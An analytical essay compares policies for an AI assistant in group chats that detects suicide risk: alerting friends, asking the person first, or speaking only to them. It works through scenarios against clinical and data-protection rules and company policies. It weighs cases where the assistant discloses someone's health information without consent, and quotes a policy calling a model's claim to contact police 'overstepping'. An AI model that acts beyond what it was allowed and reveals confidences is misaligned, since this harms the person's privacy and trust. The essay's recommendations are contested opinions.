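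Some evidence also suggests that safety plans help. McGleenan and colleagues cite a study of American veterans in which those who made a plan showed 45 per cent less suicidal behaviour over six months than those who didn't, and were more than twice as likely to attend mental health treatment. The veterans also received follow-up phone calls, and the researchers didn't assign them to the two groups at random, so the plan may explain only part of these differences. The study also can't show whether the friends named in the plans affected the results.

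The wording of the question probably matters. "Do you want me to tell someone?" is easy to answer with no, especially for someone who thinks she's a burden. The assistant could ask, "Who would be easiest to have on the phone right now? It could be a friend, your sister or a crisis line." Maya can still refuse, but she doesn't first have to decide whether she deserves help. The same approach worked for the Dutch trainee whose pupil didn't want her parents to know but agreed to involve her doctor. None of this has been tested with an assistant.

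The assistant should ask Maya in private if it can, so that she can name Tom without hurting Priya. If the product doesn't allow private messages, the assistant could invite Maya to contact whoever she likes outside the chat.

Consent should also cover what the other person is told. Maya might agree to the assistant telling Priya "Maya would like a call tonight" but not to any mention of suicide. That's a reasonable limit if Maya isn't in immediate danger, because she can tell Priya the rest herself. If she is, the assistant should explain to her that Priya needs to know because she may not call right away otherwise.

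The main weakness of asking in the moment is that Maya may not answer. The assistant can't treat her silence as consent, but she may be silent because something has gone badly wrong. If she wrote her message to the group, the assistant can ask one friend to call her without disclosing anything new. If she wrote it in private, the assistant has to decide whether the danger justifies telling someone without her agreement.

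### When danger overrides confidentiality

Clinicians faced this decision long before AI companies did. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets health professionals disclose information without consent if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. They may tell only a person who is reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat.

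British doctors have to give more weight to a refusal. The General Medical Council, which regulates them, says they should usually respect a refusal by a patient who has capacity, even if it leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death or serious harm. Capacity means being able to understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. English law presumes that adults have it, and being suicidal doesn't automatically remove it.

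Families bereaved by suicide complained that professionals applied confidentiality too rigidly and wouldn't discuss the danger with them. The Department of Health and several professional bodies responded in 2014 with a consensus statement, *Information sharing and suicide prevention*. It encourages practitioners to ask people routinely whether and how they want family and friends involved, much as McGleenan and colleagues' participants wished.

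The statement also describes when practitioners can share information without consent. If a person lacks the capacity to decide about sharing information, the practitioner should act in that person's best interests, which may include telling a relative or friend. An imminent risk of suicide may itself be a reason to doubt capacity. Disclosure can also be in the public interest, because a suicide affects many other people. In all these cases, the practitioner should share only what is relevant.

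Data protection law is stricter in one respect. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in nearly the same form in Britain, prohibits organisations from processing data about physical or mental health unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which Trusted Contact's consent box resembles. Another covers processing necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", broadly their life, but only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent".

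That condition makes the exception very narrow. It applies if Maya is unconscious. If she's awake and writes "don't tell anyone", she can evidently give or refuse consent, unless the crisis has taken away her capacity. If she has stopped replying, the assistant can't tell which of these is true, because it has only the chat and can't see her as a doctor in an emergency department could.

Other exceptions don't fit much better. Organisations may process health data that people have "manifestly made public", but a message to five friends isn't public. Britain has an exception for safeguarding adults at risk, but it requires that the person needs care and support and can't protect herself because of those needs. That would be hard to establish from a group chat. Article 9 can still apply if the assistant only infers the health information, because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled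 in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it reveals protected information indirectly.

OpenAI's help pages refer to vital interests when explaining how the company may use the contact's details, such as Priya's phone number, but they don't set out the legal basis for telling Priya about Maya's suicidal thoughts. The obvious candidate is Maya's agreement, which the assistant wouldn't have if it asked someone to check on her without her invitation.

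### Whether these exceptions cover friends and assistants

The clinical exceptions don't rule out telling a friend. HIPAA's test is whether the recipient can reduce the danger, and a friend with a key who lives ten minutes away may be better able to do that than a mother in another country. The British statement mentions friends as well as relatives. So a psychiatrist who believed Maya was in immediate danger could, in some circumstances, ring Priya.

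Telling all five friends would be much harder to justify. Tom may be abroad and another friend may be too drunk to help, so each would learn something about Maya's health without being able to make her safer. The problem is worse at work, where one colleague might go to her flat but thirty others in the channel would only find out about her health. An assistant that followed the American standard would look for one person who can act now, and would contact emergency services if it knew of no such person.

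The exceptions for clinicians don't extend to an AI assistant. HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and the businesses that handle data for them, so it normally doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone uses at home. Privacy law and the company's promises to users still limit whom the company can tell. English courts can also protect confidences shared with someone who isn't a clinician.

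There are good reasons not to extend the exceptions to assistants as they stand. A clinician can ask follow-up questions, look up Maya's history, consult a colleague and explain the decision to a regulator afterwards. The exceptions rely on clinicians' judgement because clinicians are trained and can lose their licence for judging badly. An assistant that posts in the group at 1:05 a.m. has only one alarming sentence to go on and nobody to consult. OpenAI's human reviewers supply some of the missing judgement, but they can take an hour or more, and they too see only what Maya wrote.

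This standard is too strict if Maya is about to die and Priya can stop it, because Maya's life matters more than a breach of her privacy. But the assistant doesn't know whether either condition holds, and it will face the same decision about many people who are in much less danger. The case for an exception is strongest when Maya has said privately that she intends to kill herself tonight, has stopped replying, and has a friend nearby whom the assistant can reach. It's weak when the assistant has only noticed that she turned down three invitations.

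Priya has more freedom because the GDPR doesn't apply to what people do in their private lives. If she reads Maya's message and worries, she can ring Tom or Maya's sister without needing a legal basis, though she may still have to justify that choice to Maya.

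## Three policies tested on the same conversations

Unlike Priya, who can decide for herself whom to call about Maya, the assistant's designers must choose a policy in advance for thousands of groups. Three policies cover most of their options.

The first policy is to alert peers whenever the assistant sees signs of risk, by asking someone in the group to check on the person. The second is to talk to the person first and involve others only if the person agrees or is in imminent danger. The third and most reserved policy is to speak only to the person and point them to professional help.

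### The case for each policy

The case for alerting peers is that only people can find out whether Maya is safe. An assistant can't tell whether she has read its reply, however good the reply is. The possible mistakes also look very unequal, because an unnecessary call would make Priya lose some sleep and cause Maya some embarrassment, but Maya could die if nobody makes a call she needs.

None of the organisations discussed here is on record as supporting this policy for group chats. Samaritans Radar did something similar with tweets until Samaritans, the charity that ran it, withdrew it. The Jed Foundation, an American charity for the mental health of teenagers and young adults, has a similar aim. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, it says it wants AI to encourage young people to seek human support and to connect them with it whenever possible.

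But the humans the letter refers to are mostly parents, counsellors and crisis staff. It proposes cards that let a young person reach one of them with a single tap, and referrals to crisis lines or trained people when there are warning signs. It doesn't mention group chats or asking peers to check on someone. Its suggested wording, "Who are the people in your life you can talk to?", leaves the choice to the young person, which is closer to asking first.

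Asking Maya first makes use of what she knows and the assistant doesn't, such as whom she trusts and whom she argued with that evening. It also leaves her some control, so she may be more willing to accept help and to confide again. The exception for imminent danger covers cases where waiting could be fatal.

Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist whose focus groups liked choosing a contact in advance. She wants chatbots to act less like therapists and more like bridges to other people. If a user asks a chatbot to be their therapist, she thinks it should decline and help them work out who in their life they could talk to. She thinks it should encourage human contact more strongly as distress rises, and could help the user explain to a friend what kind of support they prefer. Whiteside was describing private conversations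 with a chatbot. OpenAI also designed Trusted Contact for private conversations, and the feature asks for agreement weeks or months ahead.

One argument for speaking only to the distressed person is that the assistant can't reliably tell a crisis from a bad evening, and if it answers only Maya, nobody else hears about its mistakes. Another is that people can go on telling the assistant things they wouldn't tell anyone they know.

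This is roughly how the large companies handle one-to-one chats. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude responds with empathy, refers the user to trained people and encourages the user to contact someone they trust. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user frightened by a stranger outside their home. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services. OpenAI labels a reply in which the model claims to be contacting the police itself as "overstepping".

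Both companies give users a number and encourage them to turn to people they know, but the user still makes the contact.

### Whether the assistant could be the gatekeeper

Saltz and Leibowicz report that someone they consulted before their workshop asked whether chatbots might be "gatekeeper-equivalents" that ask questions and direct people to life-saving care. If an assistant could do a gatekeeper's job, there would be less need to wake Priya.

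An assistant has some advantages in the "question" step of QPR because it is available at 1 a.m. and can ask about suicide without getting nervous, which many human trainees find hard.

The models' ability to persuade is more doubtful. Santos and colleagues looked for five safe behaviours that come close to describing persuasion: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking. Models were inconsistent at inviting the person to keep talking, which a gatekeeper needs to do while someone makes up their mind.

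"Refer" is the weakest step. Priya can sit next to Maya while Maya rings a crisis line, but an assistant can usually only show her the number. Participants in the March 2026 workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz describe considered the warm handoff from AI to human support largely unsolved. The Jed Foundation wants companies to build warm handoffs to crisis services. Whiteside agrees, and told Frances that AI companies should fund those services so that people are ready to answer.

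Like any gatekeeper, an assistant needs the person to reply. Even an assistant that matched a trained gatekeeper might not save lives, because SEYLE found no significant reduction in suicide attempts in schools where staff had learned QPR.

### Maya writes to the group and goes quiet

To compare the policies fairly, we assume the assistant can read every message in a group and write either to everyone or privately to one member. Few current products allow all of this.

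Maya's sentence is very close to an example in OpenAI's rules: "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good." OpenAI says an indirect expression like this can point to a credible risk, and wants its models to respond as supportively as they would to an explicit statement. This guidance covers how to answer Maya, but not whether to ask anyone else for help.

| Policy | What the assistant might write | Who learns what | If Maya was not in crisis |
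|---|---|---|---|
| Alert peers | To Priya: "Maya's last message could mean she's thinking about suicide, and she's gone quiet. Can you ring her now? If you can't, write 'pass'." | Priya learns how the assistant understood a message she could already read | Maya wakes to missed calls and has to explain herself |
| Ask first | To Maya: "Your last message worried me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? Who would you most like to hear from right now?" | Only Maya hears of the concern | She finds an awkward question in the morning |
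| Speak only to the person | To Maya: "Your last message worried me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please ring a crisis line or emergency services now. I can keep talking with you." | Only Maya hears of the concern | She finds an awkward question in the morning |

The assistant could also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for gloomy humour. It would then do nothing under any of these policies, and Maya would depend on a friend noticing that she was serious.

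If Maya doesn't reply, an assistant that speaks only to her has nothing left to try. One that asks first has to decide whether she is in imminent danger, and a message that mentions no plan, followed by ten minutes of silence, doesn't establish that. On a strict reading of the policy, the assistant keeps waiting, so Maya's silence has the same effect as a refusal.

Asking first therefore needs a rule for people who don't answer. If someone writes something alarming to the whole group and doesn't answer a private message within a few minutes, the assistant could ask one friend to call. The call would then come only a few minutes later than it would under alerting peers, and Maya would get a chance to choose who calls. Alerting peers is clearly better here if asking first has no such rule.

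### Tom confides in the assistant

Suppose instead that Tom is the one struggling. On a Sunday afternoon he tells the assistant in a one-to-one chat that he often wishes he wouldn't wake up. He has no plan to kill himself, and none of his friends know how he feels.

An assistant that alerts peers might write to Priya, "Could you ring Tom today? He may be having a hard time." Priya learns from even this vague message that Tom is in trouble, and probably that he told a chatbot before he told her.

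The assistant may also be wrong about Tom, who might be writing a short story. Anthropic's classifier also detects fictional scenarios about suicide, but it only brings up a banner that the user can ignore. If the assistant messaged Priya in response to the same signal, something Tom's character said would lead it to tell her that Tom was suicidal.

If the assistant asks first, it could write: "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself, or is it more that you want things to stop? I won't tell anyone in the group unless you ask me to or I think your life is in immediate danger. Is there someone you'd like to know about this?" Tom may become more guarded when he reads the exception. But leaving it out would be worse, because he'd be relying on confidentiality the assistant didn't intend to keep.

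The assistant would also have to ask again later. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation, so Tom's first answer may be out of date half an hour later. If he then writes that he intends to die tonight and stops replying, the exception applies. If the assistant knew where he was, it would ask for emergency help. Otherwise, it would contact one friend who could reach him. The assistant could still betray his confidence needlessly by misjudging his intent, or leave him without help by missing the change.

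An assistant that speaks only to Tom could say nearly the same thing, but leave out the exception and offer to help him contact a doctor or crisis line. Tom could trust it to always keep his secret, even when he might die as a result.

OpenAI's general rules on private information support one of these two more discreet policies. OpenAI's models should treat content as confidential when nothing indicates whether it can be shared. Before passing private information to an outside party, they should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the user's request covers the disclosure. OpenAI illustrates the rules with company documents and customer feedback, and doesn't apply them to a suicidal crisis. Still, Tom asked for someone to talk to and did not ask the assistant to tell Priya.

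### Ines makes a joke at work

Ines works in a team of 32 that shares a channel with an assistant. After a difficult meeting, she writes, "If they move this deadline again, you're all invited to my funeral." Three colleagues respond with laughing faces.

If the assistant answers "Could someone check in with Ines?", 31 people, including her manager, learn that it thinks she may be suicidal. If she was serious, whoever comes to her desk may be the person she least wanted to tell.

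Under either of the other policies, the assistant would write to Ines privately: "You were probably joking about the funeral, and if so, you can ignore this. If part of you meant it, I'm here to talk." It could then ask who she'd like to contact, or give her a crisis line. If the product allows only public replies, the assistant should say nothing, because posting a crisis number under her joke would draw the channel's attention to her possible distress, just as a check-in request would. For Ines, whether the assistant can message her privately matters more than which of the two discreet policies it follows.

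Perhaps the assistant shouldn't write to her at all. OpenAI has a rule that assistants watching through a camera should wait for a sufficient signal if the danger is unclear. In its example, the assistant stays quiet when a user leaves a lit stove, then speaks up when black smoke rises from the pan.

The comparison has limits, since anyone watching can see smoke, whereas a suicidal colleague may never give a clearer sign than a dark joke. But Ines will soon mute an assistant that asks about every dark joke. A reasonable compromise would be to ask her privately when something else also suggests distress, such as a second message saying that she's not really joking.

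Models may not handle such cases of intermediate risk well. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation that asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide. The models responded fairly consistently to questions that carried very high or very low risk, but their responses to those in between varied. The study used direct questions, not workplace jokes, and newer models may do better. But a design that depends on telling Ines's joke from a disclosure should pass a test on messages like hers before an office uses it.

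### Eight teenagers share a chat

Kit is 15 and is in a group chat with seven classmates. At 11 p.m., Kit writes, "I can't keep doing this. Nobody tell my mum."

Taken literally, alerting peers would put another 15-year-old in charge of a possible suicidal crisis. A better request would be, "This could be serious, and you shouldn't handle it on your own. Could one of you get an adult you trust right now and tell them you're worried about Kit?" This shows the classmates that the assistant takes the message seriously, and an adult hears about it from one of them. That adult may well call Kit's mother, which probably means an argument if Kit was exaggerating but could mean something much worse if Kit has a reason to be afraid at home.

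An assistant that asks first can find out which adult Kit would feel safest telling. It could say, "Kit, I can't help keep this from every adult, because you may be in danger. Which adult would you feel safest telling tonight? It doesn't have to be your mum." This fits the Jed Foundation's letter, which says AI should never encourage young people to hide suicidal thoughts from trusted adults, but should help them tell a different adult if home is unsafe. The foundation also says safeguards have to protect LGBTQ teenagers who are afraid of being outed.

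OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) has a similar policy. The company's models should be especially careful with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, encourage teenagers to find trusted support offline, and urge them to contact emergency or crisis services if the risk is imminent. None of this requires Kit to consent to the search for an adult. If Kit doesn't answer or refuses to name anyone, the assistant should ask the classmates to fetch an adult, and should do so sooner than it would involve another person in Maya's case.

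If the assistant speaks only to Kit, it leaves out seven children who have read the message and the instruction to keep it from Kit's mother. Some of them will lie awake over it. For the policy to be usable with teenagers, the assistant also has to speak to these children, at least to tell them that they can involve an adult.

It would also have to persist with Kit. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. That is encouraging, but the tests were one-to-one chats, and Kit may be more eager to laugh things off in front of classmates than alone.

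The assistant may not know how old anyone is. OpenAI defaults to its under-18 settings when its systems can't determine whether a user is an adult, and the same default seems right here. A group of 19-year-olds would find it silly to be told to find an adult, but treating children as adults could leave a child to handle Kit's crisis alone.

The Jed Foundation also proposes a supportive message one to three days later, modelled on follow-up contacts that it says have reduced suicide attempts. The assistant should send this message to Kit alone. By then the classmates may be talking about something else, and a public "How are you feeling after Tuesday?" would raise the subject again.

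### Priya asks what to do

At 1:10 a.m. Priya writes to the assistant privately: "Maya's message is scaring me. Should I ring her? What do I say?" The assistant can answer: "Yes, ring now. Tell her you read it and ask if she's thinking about suicide. You don't have to fix anything, just listen. If she might act on it tonight, call emergency services."

Nobody learns anything new about Maya from this. If Priya has misread her, Priya makes an awkward call that she was already considering. The policies hardly differ here, unless someone interprets "speak only to the person" so strictly that Priya gets a crisis number and no advice. Anthropic doesn't interpret it that strictly in its protocol, which lists a user's request for guidance on helping someone in distress among the moments when support resources may be useful.

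They do differ on what comes next. An assistant that alerts peers might offer to ask Tom as well. One that asks first would suggest that Priya ask Maya before bringing in anyone else, if there is time.

Priya may also ask, "Has she said anything to you?" If she has, the assistant can't say so without breaking her confidence, and "I can't tell you that" reveals nearly as much if the assistant would otherwise have said no. OpenAI's rule for confidential content works here. A refusal should neither confirm nor deny that there is any. The assistant could reply, "I don't pass on what people write to me privately, or say whether they've written. Your worry is reason enough to ring her." It would have to give the same answer about everyone in the group, including people who have never confided in it.

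The same question could also come from a violent ex-partner. He could use Maya's whereabouts to find her, but advice on how to listen would be of little use to him. The assistant should therefore give the advice to anyone, but it shouldn't reveal her whereabouts just because someone asks in the chat.

### Whether silence could cost a life

An assistant that tells nobody about Maya may leave her to die when a phone call would have saved her. This is a serious objection to speaking only to the person, and a simple calculation shows how far it reaches. Let *p* be the probability that someone is in crisis, *B* the average benefit of a check-in request if they are, and *C* the average harm if they aren't. A request does more good than harm when

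*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *p* is 12 per cent, as it is for the hypothetical detector in the false-alarm arithmetic, the benefit must exceed about seven times the harm. If *p* is 1 per cent, it must exceed 99 times the harm.

*B* is smaller than the value of a life, because most people in crisis survive the night anyway and the friend may not answer or know how to help. Outing also hurts people who really are in crisis, which reduces *B* further. Even so, a small chance of saving Maya easily outweighs an awkward call about a message her friends have already read. For Ines, *p* is much lower, and *C* includes whatever her manager does with the information. The formula also leaves out the harm done when others hear about the request and confide less in future, which falls mostly on people like Tom.

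### Whether the friends need telling

Maya's friends have seen her message, so asking them to check on her would reveal little private information. But the request may be unnecessary if they already know she is distressed.

The other group members may have read the distressed participant's message and still be leaving it to each other to respond. By asking one of them to check on her, the assistant makes clear who should act. If a friend has already written "calling her now", the request adds nothing, and the assistant should leave it to the friends. The concern that friends are leaving it to each other doesn't apply to Tom, whose friends have seen nothing.

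### Whether asking first takes too long

People can act on suicidal thoughts quickly, so a polite question could waste critical minutes. Whiteside told Frances that she and her colleagues had written to chatbot companies to stress, among other things, that most suicidal crises are brief. That makes an hour's wait hard to defend, and it means a person who gets through a short period may be much safer. Whiteside suggests that while a chatbot connects someone in acute crisis to a crisis line, it talk with them about getting through the next ten minutes.

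If Maya is replying, the time isn't wasted, because the conversation may be helping and she may name the right person to call. If she isn't replying, waiting to contact a friend only delays help. A wait of three minutes seems defensible and thirty doesn't, but no study has established a limit. When someone has said that they are about to act, the assistant should contact a friend without waiting for permission.

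### Whether anyone rings the crisis line

An assistant that only gives out a helpline number may have done nothing if the person never calls it. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, no respondent reported calling a helpline after using a chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz write that some people don't know these services exist, and that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They also note that telling someone to call 988 isn't a safety plan.

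Supporters of this policy can reply that the assistant could make a much better referral. It could explain what happens on the call, stay in the conversation while the person waits, and offer a text line to someone who can't face talking. Anthropic's banner leads to services that people can phone, text or message online, and some of the people who answer have been through a crisis themselves.

Platforms could, in principle, easily measure whether this leads more people to make contact. The Jed Foundation wants them to publish how often users connect to 988 or make a safety plan. If most users did one or the other, speaking only to the distressed person would look far more defensible than it does now.

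### Whether the assistant can choose the right friend

Any policy that has the assistant pick a friend can go wrong because the assistant doesn't know the group. It may ask the ex-boyfriend who is causing the trouble, or interrupt a friend who has been on the phone to Maya since five past one. A request that lets the friend decline, and asks her to mention if someone is already in touch, solves only the second problem, because a hostile person won't decline.

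Of the three approaches, only asking Maya draws on what she knows about him. But she may not choose well on a bad night. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR (2026) that a bot can't replicate how a trained mental health provider helps someone identify who their contacts should be. An assistant could at least ask a follow-up question, such as "Would you feel safe if he came round?"

When Maya can't answer, the assistant might still ask the wrong person. That risk is probably worth taking with her open message, because the ex-boyfriend has read it too and can turn up without an invitation. The risk is much harder to justify with Tom's secret, because a hostile friend would learn it only from the assistant.

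### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has collected. Researchers could measure how often an assistant is right about messages like Maya's, how quickly friends respond to a private request, and whether people confide less once they know the policy. They could also compare giving someone a crisis number with connecting them directly to a counsellor. There would be little reason to alert friends if they almost never responded, and the case against alerting them would be much weaker if people confided just as freely in an assistant that sometimes told others.

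Deciding whether someone is in "imminent danger" involves both kinds of question. Evidence can show how often people who write a certain sentence and then go quiet are about to harm themselves, but not whether a rate of one in ten or one in a thousand is high enough to justify breaking a confidence.

The comparison of *B* and *C* also depends partly on values. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much embarrassment, or how many revealed secrets, a slightly better chance of survival justifies. They can also disagree about whether to respect Maya's "leave me alone" when she thinks she's a burden, and about how much say a 15-year-old should have over what a parent learns.

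Priya never agreed to be anyone's emergency contact. Some people will think that calling a distressed friend at 1 a.m. is already part of friendship, so the assistant would only be reminding her of something she'd want to do. Others will object to a company's product assigning people such duties, even if Priya would certainly call when asked.
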